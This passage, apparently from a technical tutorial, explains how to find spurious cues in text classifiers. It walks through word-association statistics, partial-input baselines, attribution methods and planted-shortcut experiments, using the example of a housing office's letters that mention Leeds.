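The scores of zero are weak evidence that a model relies on a cue. Both models that scored zero had an overall accuracy of 88.6% and a weighted F1 of 0.833, which a classifier would also get by labeling every comment non-toxic if 88.6% of them were. The larger models give a fairer comparison, and there the generative GPT-2 still does worse than BERT. However, GPT-2 and BERT also differ in architecture and pretraining, and the text experiments used a single random seed. The controlled experiments on artificial data are therefore better evidence that the generative method itself causes the difference. The text results mainly show that generative classifiers still need to be tested for spurious cues.

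## Searching the training data for words that give the label away

An audit can begin before training, because the labelled texts alone show which words go with which label. The auditor counts how many texts under each label contain each word, uses the counts to score how strongly the word is associated with a label, and reads the highest-scoring words. In the housing office's letters, these would include "Leeds" as well as "leak" and "ceiling". The scores don't show which of these words are spurious, so the auditor has to judge that separately.

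### Three scores for one word

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares how often a word w and a label y occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

PMI(w, y) = log₂ [ p(w, y) / (p(w) · p(y)) ]

In the Leeds table, 3.2% of all letters mention Leeds and are urgent. Since 4% of letters mention Leeds and 50% are urgent, we would expect 2% to do both if mentioning Leeds and being urgent were unrelated. The PMI is log₂(0.032 / 0.02), or 0.68 bits. A PMI of zero means no association, and the maximum here is 1 bit because half the letters are urgent.

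The odds ratio is the odds that a letter containing the word is urgent, divided by the odds that a letter without it is urgent. For "Leeds" this is (320 / 80) / (4,680 / 4,920), or about 4.2. A ratio of 1 would mean no association.

Neither score takes much account of how many letters it rests on. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, proposed a z-statistic that does. Let n be the number of texts containing the word, p̂ the share of them with the label, and p₀ the share expected if the word carried no information:

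z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

For Leeds, z = (0.8 − 0.5) / √(0.25 / 400) = 0.3 / 0.025 = 12. The share of urgent letters is 12 standard errors above one half, which chance can't plausibly explain. Gardner and colleagues set p₀ to one divided by the number of labels, but the label's overall share is the better choice if the labels are unevenly distributed.

Two more invented words show how the scores differ.

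| Word | Letters | Urgent | PMI (bits) | Odds ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Otley | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | infinite | 1.4 |
| Leeds | 400 | 320 | 0.68 | 4.2 | 12.0 |
| since | 4,000 | 2,200 | 0.14 | 1.4 | 6.3 |

PMI and the odds ratio both rank Otley first, based on only two letters. Researchers who use PMI therefore set a minimum count or smooth the counts. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, added 100 to every count. In the example, this would cut Otley's PMI to about 0.01 and leave Leeds with 0.49.

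The z-statistic also picks out common words, such as "since", that occur only slightly more often with one label than with the others. Gardner and colleagues applied it to SNLI, an NLI dataset of more than 500,000 sentence pairs, in which crowd workers wrote hypotheses to go with photo captions. The words with the highest z for the neutral label were "for" and "to", which PMI would rank low.

Such slight leanings can still affect a model. Gardner and colleagues gave single words as input to a model fine-tuned on SNLI, using the 50 words with the highest z and the 50 with the lowest for each label. On average, the predicted probability of the label was 8 to 15 percentage points higher for the high-scoring words than for the low-scoring ones. The difference was 2 points for a second model on RTE, an NLI dataset about a hundredth the size of SNLI. The researchers acknowledge that a one-word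 input is unnatural and that the model may treat the same words differently in a sentence.

### Testing thousands of words

If the letters contain 20,000 different words and the office tests each at the 1% level, about 200 will pass by chance even if none is related to urgency. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, which here gives 0.01 / 20,000, so a word needs a z of at least 4.89 to pass. Gardner and colleagues used this correction for the 28,000 words in SNLI.

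At that threshold, a word that appears in 4,000 letters passes if 54% of them are urgent. A word in 400 letters needs 62%, and one in 25 letters needs 99%. The normal approximation behind z is poor for such small counts. An exact calculation shows that a word found only in urgent letters must occur in at least 21 of them to pass, so a village that only three tenants mention can never pass.

The Bonferroni correction limits the chance of even one false alarm, which is stricter than an auditor needs when someone will read the list. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected proportion of false alarms on the list. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no greater than its rank times the chosen limit, divided by the number of tests. The list then includes the word with that p-value and every word ranked before it.

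A tiny association can also pass either test if the word is common enough. A word that occurs in a million letters would pass if 50.3% of them were urgent, so it makes sense to require a minimum odds ratio too. Ravuru and Srivastava got their candidate patterns from a language model and tested each one with Fisher's exact test, which works directly from the two-by-two table of counts. A pattern had to pass after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction, reach a minimum count and a minimum odds ratio, and then pass again on data held out from the search. In MNLI, a successor to SNLI with more varied sources, "never" had an odds ratio of 2.86 for contradiction.

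Repeating the test on held-out data filters out words that matched the label by chance, but not words that match it because of errors in how the data was collected. If the office splits its letters at random into two halves, "Leeds" will have a z of about 8.5 in each.

Gardner and colleagues describe such errors with a simple model of biased collection. A collector starts from balanced data but rejects a text with probability r if it contains a certain word and has the "wrong" label, and then draws another. Among the texts that contain the word, the share with the favoured label becomes

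p = 1 / (2 − r)

The Leeds share of 0.8 corresponds to an r of 0.75. Starting with equal numbers of urgent and non-urgent Leeds letters and discarding three quarters of the non-urgent ones would give the same share.

As a collection grows, this share does not change, but more words become statistically significant. A weak bias with r = 0.1 gives a share of 52.6%. The corrected test would normally miss this in 1,000 letters, but would detect it in about 8,600. Similarly, a random sample of about a quarter of SNLI had many fewer significant words than the full set. The individual correlations in the full set need not be any stronger.

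### Testing any place and any number

Individual names are often too rare to show up in a word-by-word search. Suppose 40 small towns each appear in 8 letters, 7 of them urgent. Each town has a z of only 2.1, well below the corrected threshold. A single feature for letters that name any of these towns covers 320 letters, 280 of them urgent, and has a z of 13.4.

The auditor should therefore test "mentions any town" as a separate feature. A list of place names will find most mentions, and a named-entity recogniser (a program that marks names in text) will find others. Intermediate groups, such as all towns in one county, may match how the letters were collected.

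Grouping can also hide a cue. If 80% of the 400 Leeds letters were urgent and 80% of another 400 letters mentioning Hull were not urgent, the combined feature would have a z of zero, so the single names need testing as well as the group.

Individual numbers recur even less often than individual names, so grouping matters more for numbers. Useful features include whether a letter contains any numeral, a year, a sum of money or a duration, and how many digits the letter contains. Durations may be genuine cues, so separating them from house numbers makes the later review easier.

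Text length can distort these counts because a longer letter has more chances to contain a number. In SNLI, Gururangan and colleagues found that half the hypotheses with at least 12 tokens were neutral, while a similar share of those with five or fewer were entailments. If urgent letters are longer than the others, they may contain numbers more often only because of their length. Comparing letters of similar length, or counting numerals per hundred words, would show whether numbers are associated with urgency apart from length.

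### Sorting spurious words from genuine ones

A person can sort much of the list into genuine and spurious cues by asking whether changing only that word could change the text's correct label. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, had two annotators do this for words that strongly predicted sentiment or toxicity. The annotators agreed on 96% of the words and differed mainly over slang and abbreviations.

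Reviewers should also read some of the texts behind each word, because the reason for a correlation may not be obvious from the word alone. For example, "cat" predicts contradiction in SNLI. Gururangan and colleagues suggest this is because many of the original photos show dogs, so a worker who needed a false statement could change the dog to a cat.

Wang and Culotta also looked for evidence within the data by matching sentences. For each sentence s containing a word w, they searched for the sentence s* that lacks w but has the most similar context. They took up to five words on each side, represented them using BERT's internal activations, and chose the closest match. With labels of +1 and −1, the estimated effect of the word over N sentences is

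τ(w) = (1 / N) Σ (label of s − label of s*)

A film-review sentence ending "under the direction of spielberg" matched one ending "under the direction of kevin". Both were positive, which suggests that the director's name did not determine the label. A sentence beginning "it's refreshing to see a movie that" matched a negative one with "rare" in place of "refreshing". If most matches for "refreshing" follow this pattern, the word is probably a genuine cue.

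This works only if the surrounding words carry information about the label. Suppose a tenant writes, "I am a tenant in Leeds and am writing to you about", and the best match has the same wording with "Hull" in place of "Leeds". Neither passage shows whether the letter is urgent, so the labels of matched letters differ, on average, as much as those of Leeds letters and all other letters. The average label is 0.6 for Leeds letters and −0.025 for the others, which gives τ = 0.625 and makes a spurious word look genuine. Wang and Culotta used short texts, mostly single sentences, where a window of ten words covers much of what the writer said.

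They trained a small classifier on the annotators' judgements to separate spurious words from genuine ones, using τ, the closeness of the matches and other features. They measured it by AUC, which here is the chance that it ranks a random spurious word as more likely to be spurious than a random genuine one. Guessing gives 0.5. The classifier scored between 0.66 and 0.82 on four datasets, and between 0.70 and 0.74 when they trained it on one dataset and applied it to another.

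That is good enough to decide which words a person should review first, but not to replace the review. Many errors involved genuine words that were too rare to have good matches, and place names are often just as rare.

Removing the words most likely to be spurious improved a sentiment classifier's performance on sentences where those words were misleading, by up to 20% for film reviews and up to 30% for book reviews. It reduced performance by about 20% on sentences where the words had been helpful. There were more of these sentences, so the overall score fell.

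### Whether any single word may inform the label

A reviewer can separate genuine from spurious words only if some words are genuine. Gardner and colleagues argue that none are in tasks meant to test language understanding. In their view, meaning comes from how words combine, so a competent reader would not judge a review by the word "amazing" alone, because it might follow "not" or be sarcastic. They define a competency problem as a task in which every label is equally likely given any single word.

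The proposal depends on what the classifier is for. Gardner and colleagues accept that the correlation between "amazing" and praise is useful to someone who only wants to classify reviews accurately. They object that a high score achieved this way reflects how often reviewers use certain words, and does not show that a machine understands the reviews.

Eisenstein replied that a word like "Leeds" can predict the label when the label does not depend on it, and that the label can also depend on a word that does not predict it. For example, "not" might be equally common in urgent and other letters, and so get a z of zero, but deleting it from "the heating is not working" would remove the complaint. Eisenstein recommends concentrating on words that predict the label when it should not depend on them.

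Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, accepted the premise that any word can mislead and followed it further. Their toy training set has four phrases:

| Phrase | Sentiment |
|---|---|
| very good | positive |
| very bad | negative |
| not good | negative |
| not bad | positive |

If a dataset contains each word once with each label, no single word predicts the label. A model could still memorise word pairs, learn that "very good" is always positive, and so misread "not very good". By the same reasoning, pairs need balancing too, and then longer combinations. But balancing every combination up to the length of the longest text leaves the model nothing to learn from. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether an intermediate level of balancing would be useful.

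They also argue that balancing everything would be undesirable even if it were possible, because people rely on default meanings when the context is incomplete. A reader assumes that someone who received a gift was pleased, although there are exceptions. A housing officer who reads only "burst pipe" should treat the letter as urgent.

Eisenstein's criterion is the most practical for auditing a working classifier. The z-statistic is a good way to compile the list whichever side is right, but treating every entry as a fault would mean removing relevant words like "leak" along with place names like "Leeds". Gardner and colleagues' warning still applies to the words that stay, because a classifier that relies on "leak" alone will misfile a letter thanking the office for fixing a leak.

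### Training a classifier on part of the input

Each word score covers only one feature, and the auditor has to think of that feature first. A partial-input baseline is a classifier trained on a part of the input that should not be enough to determine the label. If it does much better than always choosing the most common label, that part contains some cue to the label.

The best-known cases come from NLI, where a hypothesis on its own should not reveal whether it follows from a premise. Gururangan and colleagues trained fastText, a simple classifier that uses single words and word pairs, on the hypotheses alone. It labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly, while always choosing the most common label would have scored 34.3%. On the two MNLI test sets it scored 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with about 35% for the most common label.

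Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) ran a similar test on ten datasets in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*. Their model beat the majority baseline on six of them and reached 69.0% accuracy on SNLI. Some single words in SNLI almost determined the label. All 52 hypotheses containing "Nobody" were contradictions, as were 88% of the 108 containing "sleeping". Writing that someone was asleep was an easy way to make a false statement, because a sleeping person can't be doing whatever the photo caption describes.

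The instructions given to SNLI workers may have encouraged such habits. According to Gururangan and colleagues, the example in them paired a premise about two dogs running through a field with the entailed hypothesis "There are animals outdoors". "Outdoors" and "animal" were among the five words most strongly associated with entailment in the finished dataset.

A baseline can also use cues that are not tied to particular words. In one dataset, a program had made some false hypotheses by replacing a word with an unsuitable one, which often left the sentence ungrammatical. Poliak and colleagues found few words there that gave the label away, yet their model still beat the majority baseline. They checked 50 hypotheses that the model had correctly labelled as not entailed and 50 that it had correctly labelled as entailed. Only 20% of the first group were grammatical, compared with 88% of the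 second.

Some successes reflect real knowledge about the world rather than a defect in the data. Another dataset asked about properties such as whether a participant in an event was sentient. The model could guess that "Experts were sentient" was true and "The campaign was sentient" was false because experts are people and campaigns are not. Such examples still do not test inference from the premise.

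Researchers still use these baselines. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) builds one from ELECTRA, a pretrained language model. Some baselines, such as the metadata-only news classifier in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, use no text at all.

### A classifier that sees only place names and numerals

A tenant's letter has no separate premise and hypothesis, but the auditor can still choose a part that should not give the label. To test for the cues in this example, the housing office would keep only place names and numerals. The steps follow a general recipe in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019):

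1. Decide exactly what to keep. Here it is the names of towns and anything written in digits.
2. Reduce every training and test letter in the same way. "The boiler at 14 Mill Street, Leeds has been dead for 3 days" becomes "14 Leeds 3".
3. Train a new classifier from scratch on the reduced training letters.
4. Test it on the reduced test letters and compare it with the majority baseline.

Testing one version with only the names and another with only the numerals shows which of them predicts the label. Another version replaces every town with the word "town" and every figure with the word "number". If a classifier does as well on this version as on the original, the cue is whether the letter mentions a place or a figure at all, not which one.

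Overall accuracy can hide the result, because most letters don't mention a town. If the classifier learns only the rule about Leeds, its expected accuracy on a test set of 2,000 letters is 52.4%, which is about two standard errors above chance and easy to dismiss. But about 80 of those letters will mention Leeds, and the classifier should get 64 of them right, which is more than five standard errors above chance. The office should report accuracy separately for letters that aren't empty after the reduction.

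Another suitable measure is recall (the true-positive rate) at a low false-positive rate, the share of other letters that the classifier wrongly flags. The Leeds rule has a recall of 6.4% and a false-positive rate of 1.6%. If city names carried no information about the label, the two rates would be equal.

### Dates that gave the label away

Researchers who study membership inference have met this problem in their evaluations. A membership-inference attack is a method for determining whether a particular text was in a model's training data. To evaluate one, researchers need texts that were in the data, called members, and comparable texts that were not. Developers of large language models often don't disclose their training data, so researchers have assembled both groups afterwards, often by treating older texts as members and newer ones as non-members.

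Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, tested eight such evaluation sets with simple methods that did not use the model under attack. In one set, WikiMIA, the members come from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and the non-members from pages about events after the start of 2023. The simplest rule classified a passage as a member if the latest date in it was before 2023. For a set of research papers, the rule classified a paper as a member if it cited only work from before 2022.

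| Evaluation set and rule | False-positive rate | Best published attack, true-positive rate | Rule without the model, true-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA, dates only | 5% | 43.2% | 52.3% |
| WikiMIA, all words | 5% | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| Research papers, citation years only | 1% | 5.9% | 10.6% |

The citation rule produced no false positives. The set of papers was not public, so Das and colleagues rebuilt it from the published description, which makes that comparison less exact than the others.

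Choosing members and non-members from adjacent months did not completely remove the cue. Papers from March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain "GPT-4" or a tag used in submissions to one conference. With this split, a rule based on a few telling words scored 2.7% and the best attack scored 2.5%, so very little signal remained for either.

Some combination of words will always separate two fixed groups of texts, so Das and colleagues had to rule out memorisation for their word-based rules. They chose the words on 80% of the data and measured success on the other 20%. A set of book extracts needed a further check, because a character's name can identify the book. When they kept all extracts by the same author in either the training or the test part, the AUC fell from 91.4% to 80.3%, still well above chance. The housing office should likewise keep all of a tenant's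 letters in the same part.

These results show that the evaluations could not distinguish an attack that detects training data from one that detects old text. On some of these evaluations, a date rule did better than the published attacks. The results do not prove that the attacks relied on dates.

### What a failed baseline leaves open

A baseline that does no better than chance has found no cue in the part of the text it was given, but there may be a cue in another part or in a combination of parts. Suppose that Leeds letters are urgent only when they contain a number, and Hull letters only when they don't. If the counts are balanced, a baseline given only the town names and one given only the numbers will both score at chance, even though the town and the presence or absence of a number together always determine the label.

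Feng and colleagues built an NLI dataset by adding one code word to the premise and another to the hypothesis, so that the two words together identified the label but neither did so alone. A model given both sentences could reach perfect accuracy from the code words alone, while a baseline given only one sentence could not exploit them.

A similar pattern appears in real data. A BERT classifier that saw only SNLI hypotheses was right 70.1% of the time. Adding just the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6%, which solved 15% of the examples the classifier had got wrong from the hypothesis alone. For example, the classifier changed its label for "The young boy is crying" to contradiction when the added noun was "camera". Children in photo captions tend to smile at cameras, but a person could not tell from that word alone whether the boy is crying.

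The housing office can't conclude that its letters are free of spurious cues just because the names-and-numerals baseline failed to predict the label. That baseline didn't use stock phrases, spelling or layout, and a simple model may miss combinations of the names and numerals it did use.

### What a successful baseline leaves open

A high baseline score shows that a cue exists, but the model the office wants to use has the full text and may rely on better evidence. Gururangan and colleagues went further and argued that existing NLI models depended heavily on artifacts. They divided the test sets into examples that their hypothesis-only classifier got right and those it got wrong. On SNLI, the best of three full-input models scored 93.4% on the first group and 72.7% on the second. The gap fits their view, but examples without an obvious cue may also be harder for other reasons.

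Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested the claim more directly. They selected examples that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting model had labelled correctly, and rewrote the premise so that the correct label changed. A model that ignored the premise would have kept its old answer. One hypothesis said that a girl was riding her ox in a desert, and they changed her location in the premise from a green field to the Sahara.

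Srikanth and Rudinger made 300 such edits to SNLI examples and 300 to a related dataset. The full-input RoBERTa model averaged about 73% on the edited SNLI examples, so it must often have used the premise. But it had scored 91% on the ordinary test set, and it reached only 42% on edits that turned a neutral example into an entailment. The title therefore slightly overstates the results. In their summary, Srikanth and Rudinger more carefully call partial-input baselines "agnostic warning signs".

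In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) found that how much models attend to each part of the input varies with the dataset. They replaced one part of each input with the same part of a random other example, which almost always removes any relation between the two parts, and counted how often the model changed its prediction. Models trained on MNLI did so in only 47% to 82% of cases. Models trained on three reading-comprehension datasets did so in more than 95% of cases, even though baselines given only part of the input had scored 32 to 71 points above the majority baseline on those datasets.

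A model can pass this test while relying on a different cue. For example, a model that only checks whether two sentences share many words would also change its answer for most random pairs. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) studies models that look for the error in an AI agent's record of actions. It tests whether they rely on a cue by moving the cue within a record without moving the error.

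## Finding out which words the trained model uses

Once the housing office has trained a classifier on the full letters, it needs to know which words the classifier relies on. If the classifier adds up one weight per word, the office can read the weights directly. A fine-tuned language model has no single weight for each word, because its layers repeatedly mix information from all the words in a letter. The office then has to estimate the influence of "Leeds" with an attribution method, which scores how much each word in a text contributed to a prediction.

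### Scoring the words in one text

Let f(x) be the model's output for a label such as "urgent", where x₁ to xₙ are the embeddings of the tokens in the text. The gradient of f with respect to xᵢ measures how fast the output changes when the embedding of token i changes slightly. It consists of hundreds of numbers, one for each dimension of the embedding, which can be reduced to one score in several ways. The length of the gradient vector shows how sensitive the model is to the token, but not which label the token favours. Another method averages the numbers. A third, called gradient times input, multiplies each number by the matching number in the embedding and adds the products.

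Gradients can be misleading when a model is confident. Suppose the probability of "urgent" is 1 / (1 + e^(4 − 8t)), where t rises from 0 to 1 as a word goes from absent to fully present. The word raises the probability from 0.02 to 0.98, but the gradient at t = 1 is only 0.14 because the curve has flattened out. Integrated gradients avoids this by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a baseline b, which represents a text without information, to the real text:

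IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · (1/m) Σₖ₌₁ᵐ ∇ₓᵢ f(b + (k/m)(x − b))

Here m is the number of steps. With enough steps, the score in the example approaches 0.96, the full change in probability. The baseline can be all zeros or a placeholder token, and the choice affects the scores.

LIME needs only the model's outputs. It makes perhaps 1,000 copies of a letter with random words hidden and runs the classifier on each. It then fits a linear model that predicts the classifier's output from which words are visible, and uses each word's coefficient as its score. Copies closer to the original get more weight in the fit. If hiding "Leeds" tends to lower the probability of "urgent", "Leeds" gets a positive score.

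### Tracing a prediction to training texts

Another type of attribution links a prediction to training texts. Some methods estimate how the prediction would change if a training text had more weight in training. Others find the training texts whose representations in the model are most similar to that of the input text. The auditor then has to work out what those texts have in common.

Pezeshkpour and colleagues combined the two types by retrieving influential training texts and then scoring the words in them. This can reveal a pattern that scoring the words in the new text would not. For example, NLI models tend to predict entailment when the hypothesis repeats words from the premise. In a test set where every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise, any highlighted word will be a shared one. Training pairs usually share only some of their words, so a highlighted shared word is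 more informative there. One version of the combined method ranked a shared word first in 72% of cases, compared with 17% for random choice.

### Editing a text until the prediction changes

*Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MICE)* (Ross, Marasović and Peters, 2020) presents a method, MiCE, that explains a prediction by finding a small, fluent edit that changes it. MiCE uses a second language model as an editor. The researchers hide the words in the training texts that have the largest gradients, then fine-tune the editor to fill the gaps from the remaining text and the label, so it learns which words suit each label.

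To explain a new prediction, MiCE hides part of the text, gives an editor model the opposite label and runs the classifier on the editor's suggestions. It varies how much text it hides and stops once a suggestion changes the prediction. On 5,000 film reviews, it changed the prediction every time, with edits that averaged 17% to 19% of the review's length. The search takes about 15 seconds per review and doesn't guarantee the smallest possible edit, so some of the changed words may not matter.

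### From single texts to a ranked word list

The office can't inspect the scores for thousands of letters one by one, and a few letters may not be representative. It can average each word's scores over all the letters, but the scores may be on different scales in different letters, and a rare word can get a high average by chance. Pezeshkpour and colleagues avoid the problem of differing scales by counting how often each word ranks first.

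Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, address the second problem with a penalty. They start from BERT's attention weights, the proportions in which the model copies information from each token to another. For each word, they average the attention it receives from the position where BERT makes its prediction, weighted by the predicted probability. They rescale this average to get an importance I, and then compute

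score = log I − λ / log(1 + c)

where c is the number of times the word occurs and λ sets the size of the penalty. With λ = 6 and natural logarithms, a village mentioned twice loses 5.5 points and a city mentioned 400 times loses 1.0. The village would need about 86 times the city's importance to rank equally. The choice of λ matters more than the researchers suggest, since the top 50 words for λ = 4 and λ = 10 overlapped by only 56%.

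In *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience*, Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova (2023) tested whether such a list contains words the model uses. They averaged gradient scores over toxic comments, took the ten highest-scoring words and inserted each into 10,000 harmless comments. The predicted probability of toxicity rose by 0.41 on average, compared with 0.31 for the ten words with the highest PMI. Nearly all the words on their list were insults or swear words, so a high rank shows that a word affects the model's predictions but doesn't show that the word is spurious.

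Wang and colleagues try to separate spurious words from genuine ones in two further steps. They run the same model on a second dataset for the same task and keep the words that are important only in the first. "Spielberg" might matter in film reviews but not in restaurant reviews, whereas "terrible" should matter in both. This step also keeps genuine words that are specific to one subject, such as "delicious", so they then replace each remaining word with synonyms and discard it if accuracy barely changes. The table shows how many of the top 50 words human annotators judged to be spurious after each step.

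| Dataset | Ranking alone | After comparing datasets | After swapping synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences (SST-2) | 2% | 4% | 32% |
| Yelp reviews | 18% | 30% | 56% |
| Amazon kitchen reviews | 78% | 100% | 100% |

The annotators judged only whether a word determined the sentiment of some sample sentences. Their answers confirm that "Pyrex" and "burgers" don't express an opinion, but don't show that the model made many errors by relying on them.

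Comparing datasets would be less useful for place names. If the office compared its letters with those of a landlord in Cornwall, "Leeds" would stand out, but so would every other Yorkshire town, because Cornish tenants don't mention them. The comparison would also miss any cue that appears in both sets of letters.

### Ratings in film reviews

The best-documented numerical cue comes from the IMDB dataset, where the task is to label film reviews as positive or negative. Some reviewers state a score, such as "7/10". Ebert and colleagues searched for such patterns and found them in at least 12% of the reviews.

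Ross and colleagues found the numerical rating cue while reading MiCE's edits for a RoBERTa classifier with 95.9% accuracy. One review praised a film's "outstanding acting abilities" and called it fun and stylish. MiCE changed the closing "7/10" to "4/10" and left all the praise in place, and the prediction became negative.

To see whether this was common, the researchers compared how often MiCE removed or inserted each token with how often the token occurred in the reviews. These were the five most over-represented tokens in each group:

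| Change in prediction | Removed | Inserted |
|---|---|---|
| To positive | 4/10, ridiculous, horrible, 4, predictable | excellent, enjoy, amazing, entertaining, 10 |
| To negative | 10/10, 8/10, 7/10, 9, enjoyable | awful, disappointed, 1, 4, annoying |

The table covers only the 902 of the 5,000 reviews for which MiCE needed to change no more than about 5% of the text. That selection favours cues that can change a prediction almost on their own, so the table doesn't show how much the model relied on ratings overall.

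Pezeshkpour and colleagues measured the reliance directly for a BERT classifier trained on 5,000 reviews. They took 100 test reviews that all contained a rating and changed it in three ways:

- deleting the rating changed 9% of the predictions;
- inverting it by subtracting it from 10, so that 1 became 9, changed 34%;
- replacing it with 1 in positive reviews and 10 in negative ones changed 38%.

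Deleting the rating probably had the smallest effect because the remaining text usually supports the same label. Inverting the rating makes it contradict the text, and this changed the prediction in 34% of the reviews. The prediction stayed the same in the others, so the classifier did not generally ignore the text. With only 100 reviews, the margin of error is about nine percentage points.

The researchers then checked how often each attribution method put a number from 1 to 10 among its top five words for a review. Plain gradients did so for 64% of reviews, integrated gradients for 78%, and the best combined method for 99%. The combined method found the training reviews that the model represented as most and least similar to the test review, trained a simple classifier to tell the two groups apart, and listed the words with the highest weights. Other combinations scored as low as 48%, so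 the 99% partly reflects picking the best of several methods on the same 100 reviews.

PMI scored 20% because one of the top five words in its single list for the whole training set was a number, so its score isn't directly comparable to those of the attribution methods. Those methods also had the advantage of being tested on reviews chosen because they contained ratings.

Ebert and colleagues made the test harder by sampling reviews without regard to whether they contained a rating. Of the 2,500 reviews they sampled, all labelled negative by a BERT classifier, 245 contained one. They scored each word by the length of the gradient, represented each review by its five highest-scoring words, and used an algorithm to sort the reviews into five clusters. The top terms in one cluster were "10", "4", "3", "/" and "2". In that cluster, 98% of the reviews contained a rating, and it held 50% of all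 the reviews with one. With 20 clusters, these figures were 98% and 47%.

In most of the rated reviews outside the cluster, no more than one of the top five words was a digit. Either the model relied on other words in those reviews, or the gradients did not show that it used the rating.

Clusters based on PMI did little better than chance. Even in the best one, only 12% of the reviews contained ratings. A "3" can appear in any review, as in "3 friends", so the digit alone is weak evidence of the label. Clusters based on integrated gradients did about as badly, at 13%, although Pezeshkpour and colleagues had found the same method fairly successful.

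### Whether a rating is spurious

These experiments show that the classifiers used ratings, but whether that is a flaw depends on the task. Pezeshkpour and colleagues assume that a classifier should use only the prose, but a film site sorting its own reviews would lose accuracy by ignoring the ratings.

A changed prediction on an edited review is not necessarily a mistake, because the correct label is unclear. A person who reads warm praise followed by "4/10" might conclude that the reviewer was disappointed overall, or that the score was a typing error.

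The case for calling the rating spurious is stronger if the classifier will also process other texts. A model that has learned to treat "4" as a sign of a bad film might misread "4/5", or a comment that 4 of the 10 episodes were superb. Checking for such errors requires test texts where the number is not a score out of ten.

### Testing attribution methods on planted cues

Attribution methods can disagree completely about how much a word matters. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) shows a film-review sentence in which the name "eastwood" got the highest score from the length of the gradient, the lowest from LIME and from gradient times input, and a middling one from integrated gradients. A developer could not tell from these scores whether the model relied on names.

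To find out which methods to trust, the researchers planted cues in a real dataset. They added 20% more examples, each containing made-up tokens that determined its label. Models trained on the result scored at least 99.7% on test texts labelled by the same rule, whereas models trained on the original data scored 50%. The first group must therefore have used the planted tokens, so a good method should rank those tokens at the top.

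The table gives the share of planted tokens that each method found on IMDB. In the single-token case, one token determines the label, while in the pair case, the label depends on which of two tokens comes first. An LSTM is an older type of network that reads text word by word.

| Method | BERT, single token | BERT, pair | LSTM, single token | LSTM, pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length | 99% | 96% | 100% | 52% |
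| Gradient, mean | 41% | 41% | 25% | 20% |
| Gradient times input | 59% | 50% | 100% | 81% |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 59% | 50% | 99% | 80% |
| Integrated gradients, placeholder baseline | 99% | 61% | 100% | 79% |
| LIME, 3,000 copies | 99% | 71% | 100% | 80% |

Gradient length was the best choice for BERT but the second worst for finding pairs in the LSTM. Settings that a user might leave at their defaults, such as the baseline for integrated gradients, made a large difference. These results may also help explain why integrated gradients failed in the clustering experiment, since a rating like "4/10" consists of several tokens whose order matters.

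The housing office could run the same test on its own data before choosing a method. It would plant a made-up town in a copy of the letters, retrain the classifier and check which method ranks the town first. A method that passes might still miss "Leeds", because the planted cue always determines the label and "Leeds" goes with urgency only 80% of the time. Bastings and colleagues also trained each model only once.

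### Cues nobody suspects

An auditor who suspects a word can look up its score. Finding an unsuspected cue is harder, as Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) report in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained image classifiers to rely on planted signals, such as a hospital's tag on the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty. When the cue was known and easy to see, attribution could confirm that a model used it. When the researchers looked only at images without the cue, the explanations did not reliably distinguish models that used it from models that did not. Some methods also highlighted the cue for models that did not use it.

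They then asked 200 people to judge whether a dog-breed classifier was fit for use. They did not tell half of the groups about possible spurious signals, and none of the explanations helped those participants detect the problem. Among participants who knew what to look for, only one method helped, and only when the signal was visible. That method measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user names in advance.

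*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to compare explanation methods when the cue is unknown. Its subtitle is more hopeful, with the claim that some of these methods "may be effective".

Text may be easier to audit than images because a ranked list shows the suspect words directly. Ebert and colleagues found a stock phrase this way in a set of Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. One cluster consisted of software-generated comments beginning "redirect talk:", which made up more than 1% of the test set. The model apparently treated the phrase as a strong sign that a comment was harmless, but PMI did not associate "redirect" or "talk" with the harmless class.

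People still miss many cues in text, even with methods that help explain a model's predictions. Pezeshkpour and colleagues planted adjectives, first names or pronouns as cues in film reviews and asked nine graduate students in the field to identify them. Each student saw ten misclassified reviews per task and could try new inputs on the model. The students identified 3.7% of the cues from influential training reviews alone, 31.6% with integrated gradients and 47.0% with a method that combined the two. They also knew there was a cue to find, which an auditor usually doesn't know.

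### Tracing an actor's name through the model

Word scores don't show how a cue changes the prediction inside the model. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) studied this in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, using GPT-2, a language model from 2019. They shortened IMDB reviews to two sentences and inserted actors' names into some of the training reviews. In one version, they added Morgan Freeman's name to some of the positive reviews and Adam Sandler's to some of the negative ones.

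Only about 0.3% of the training reviews contained an inserted name, compared with the 4% of housing letters that mention Leeds. Still, accuracy on positive reviews fell from 84% to 54% when the researchers replaced the original actor's name with the one linked to negative reviews. The opposite swap reduced accuracy on negative reviews from 70% to 33%.

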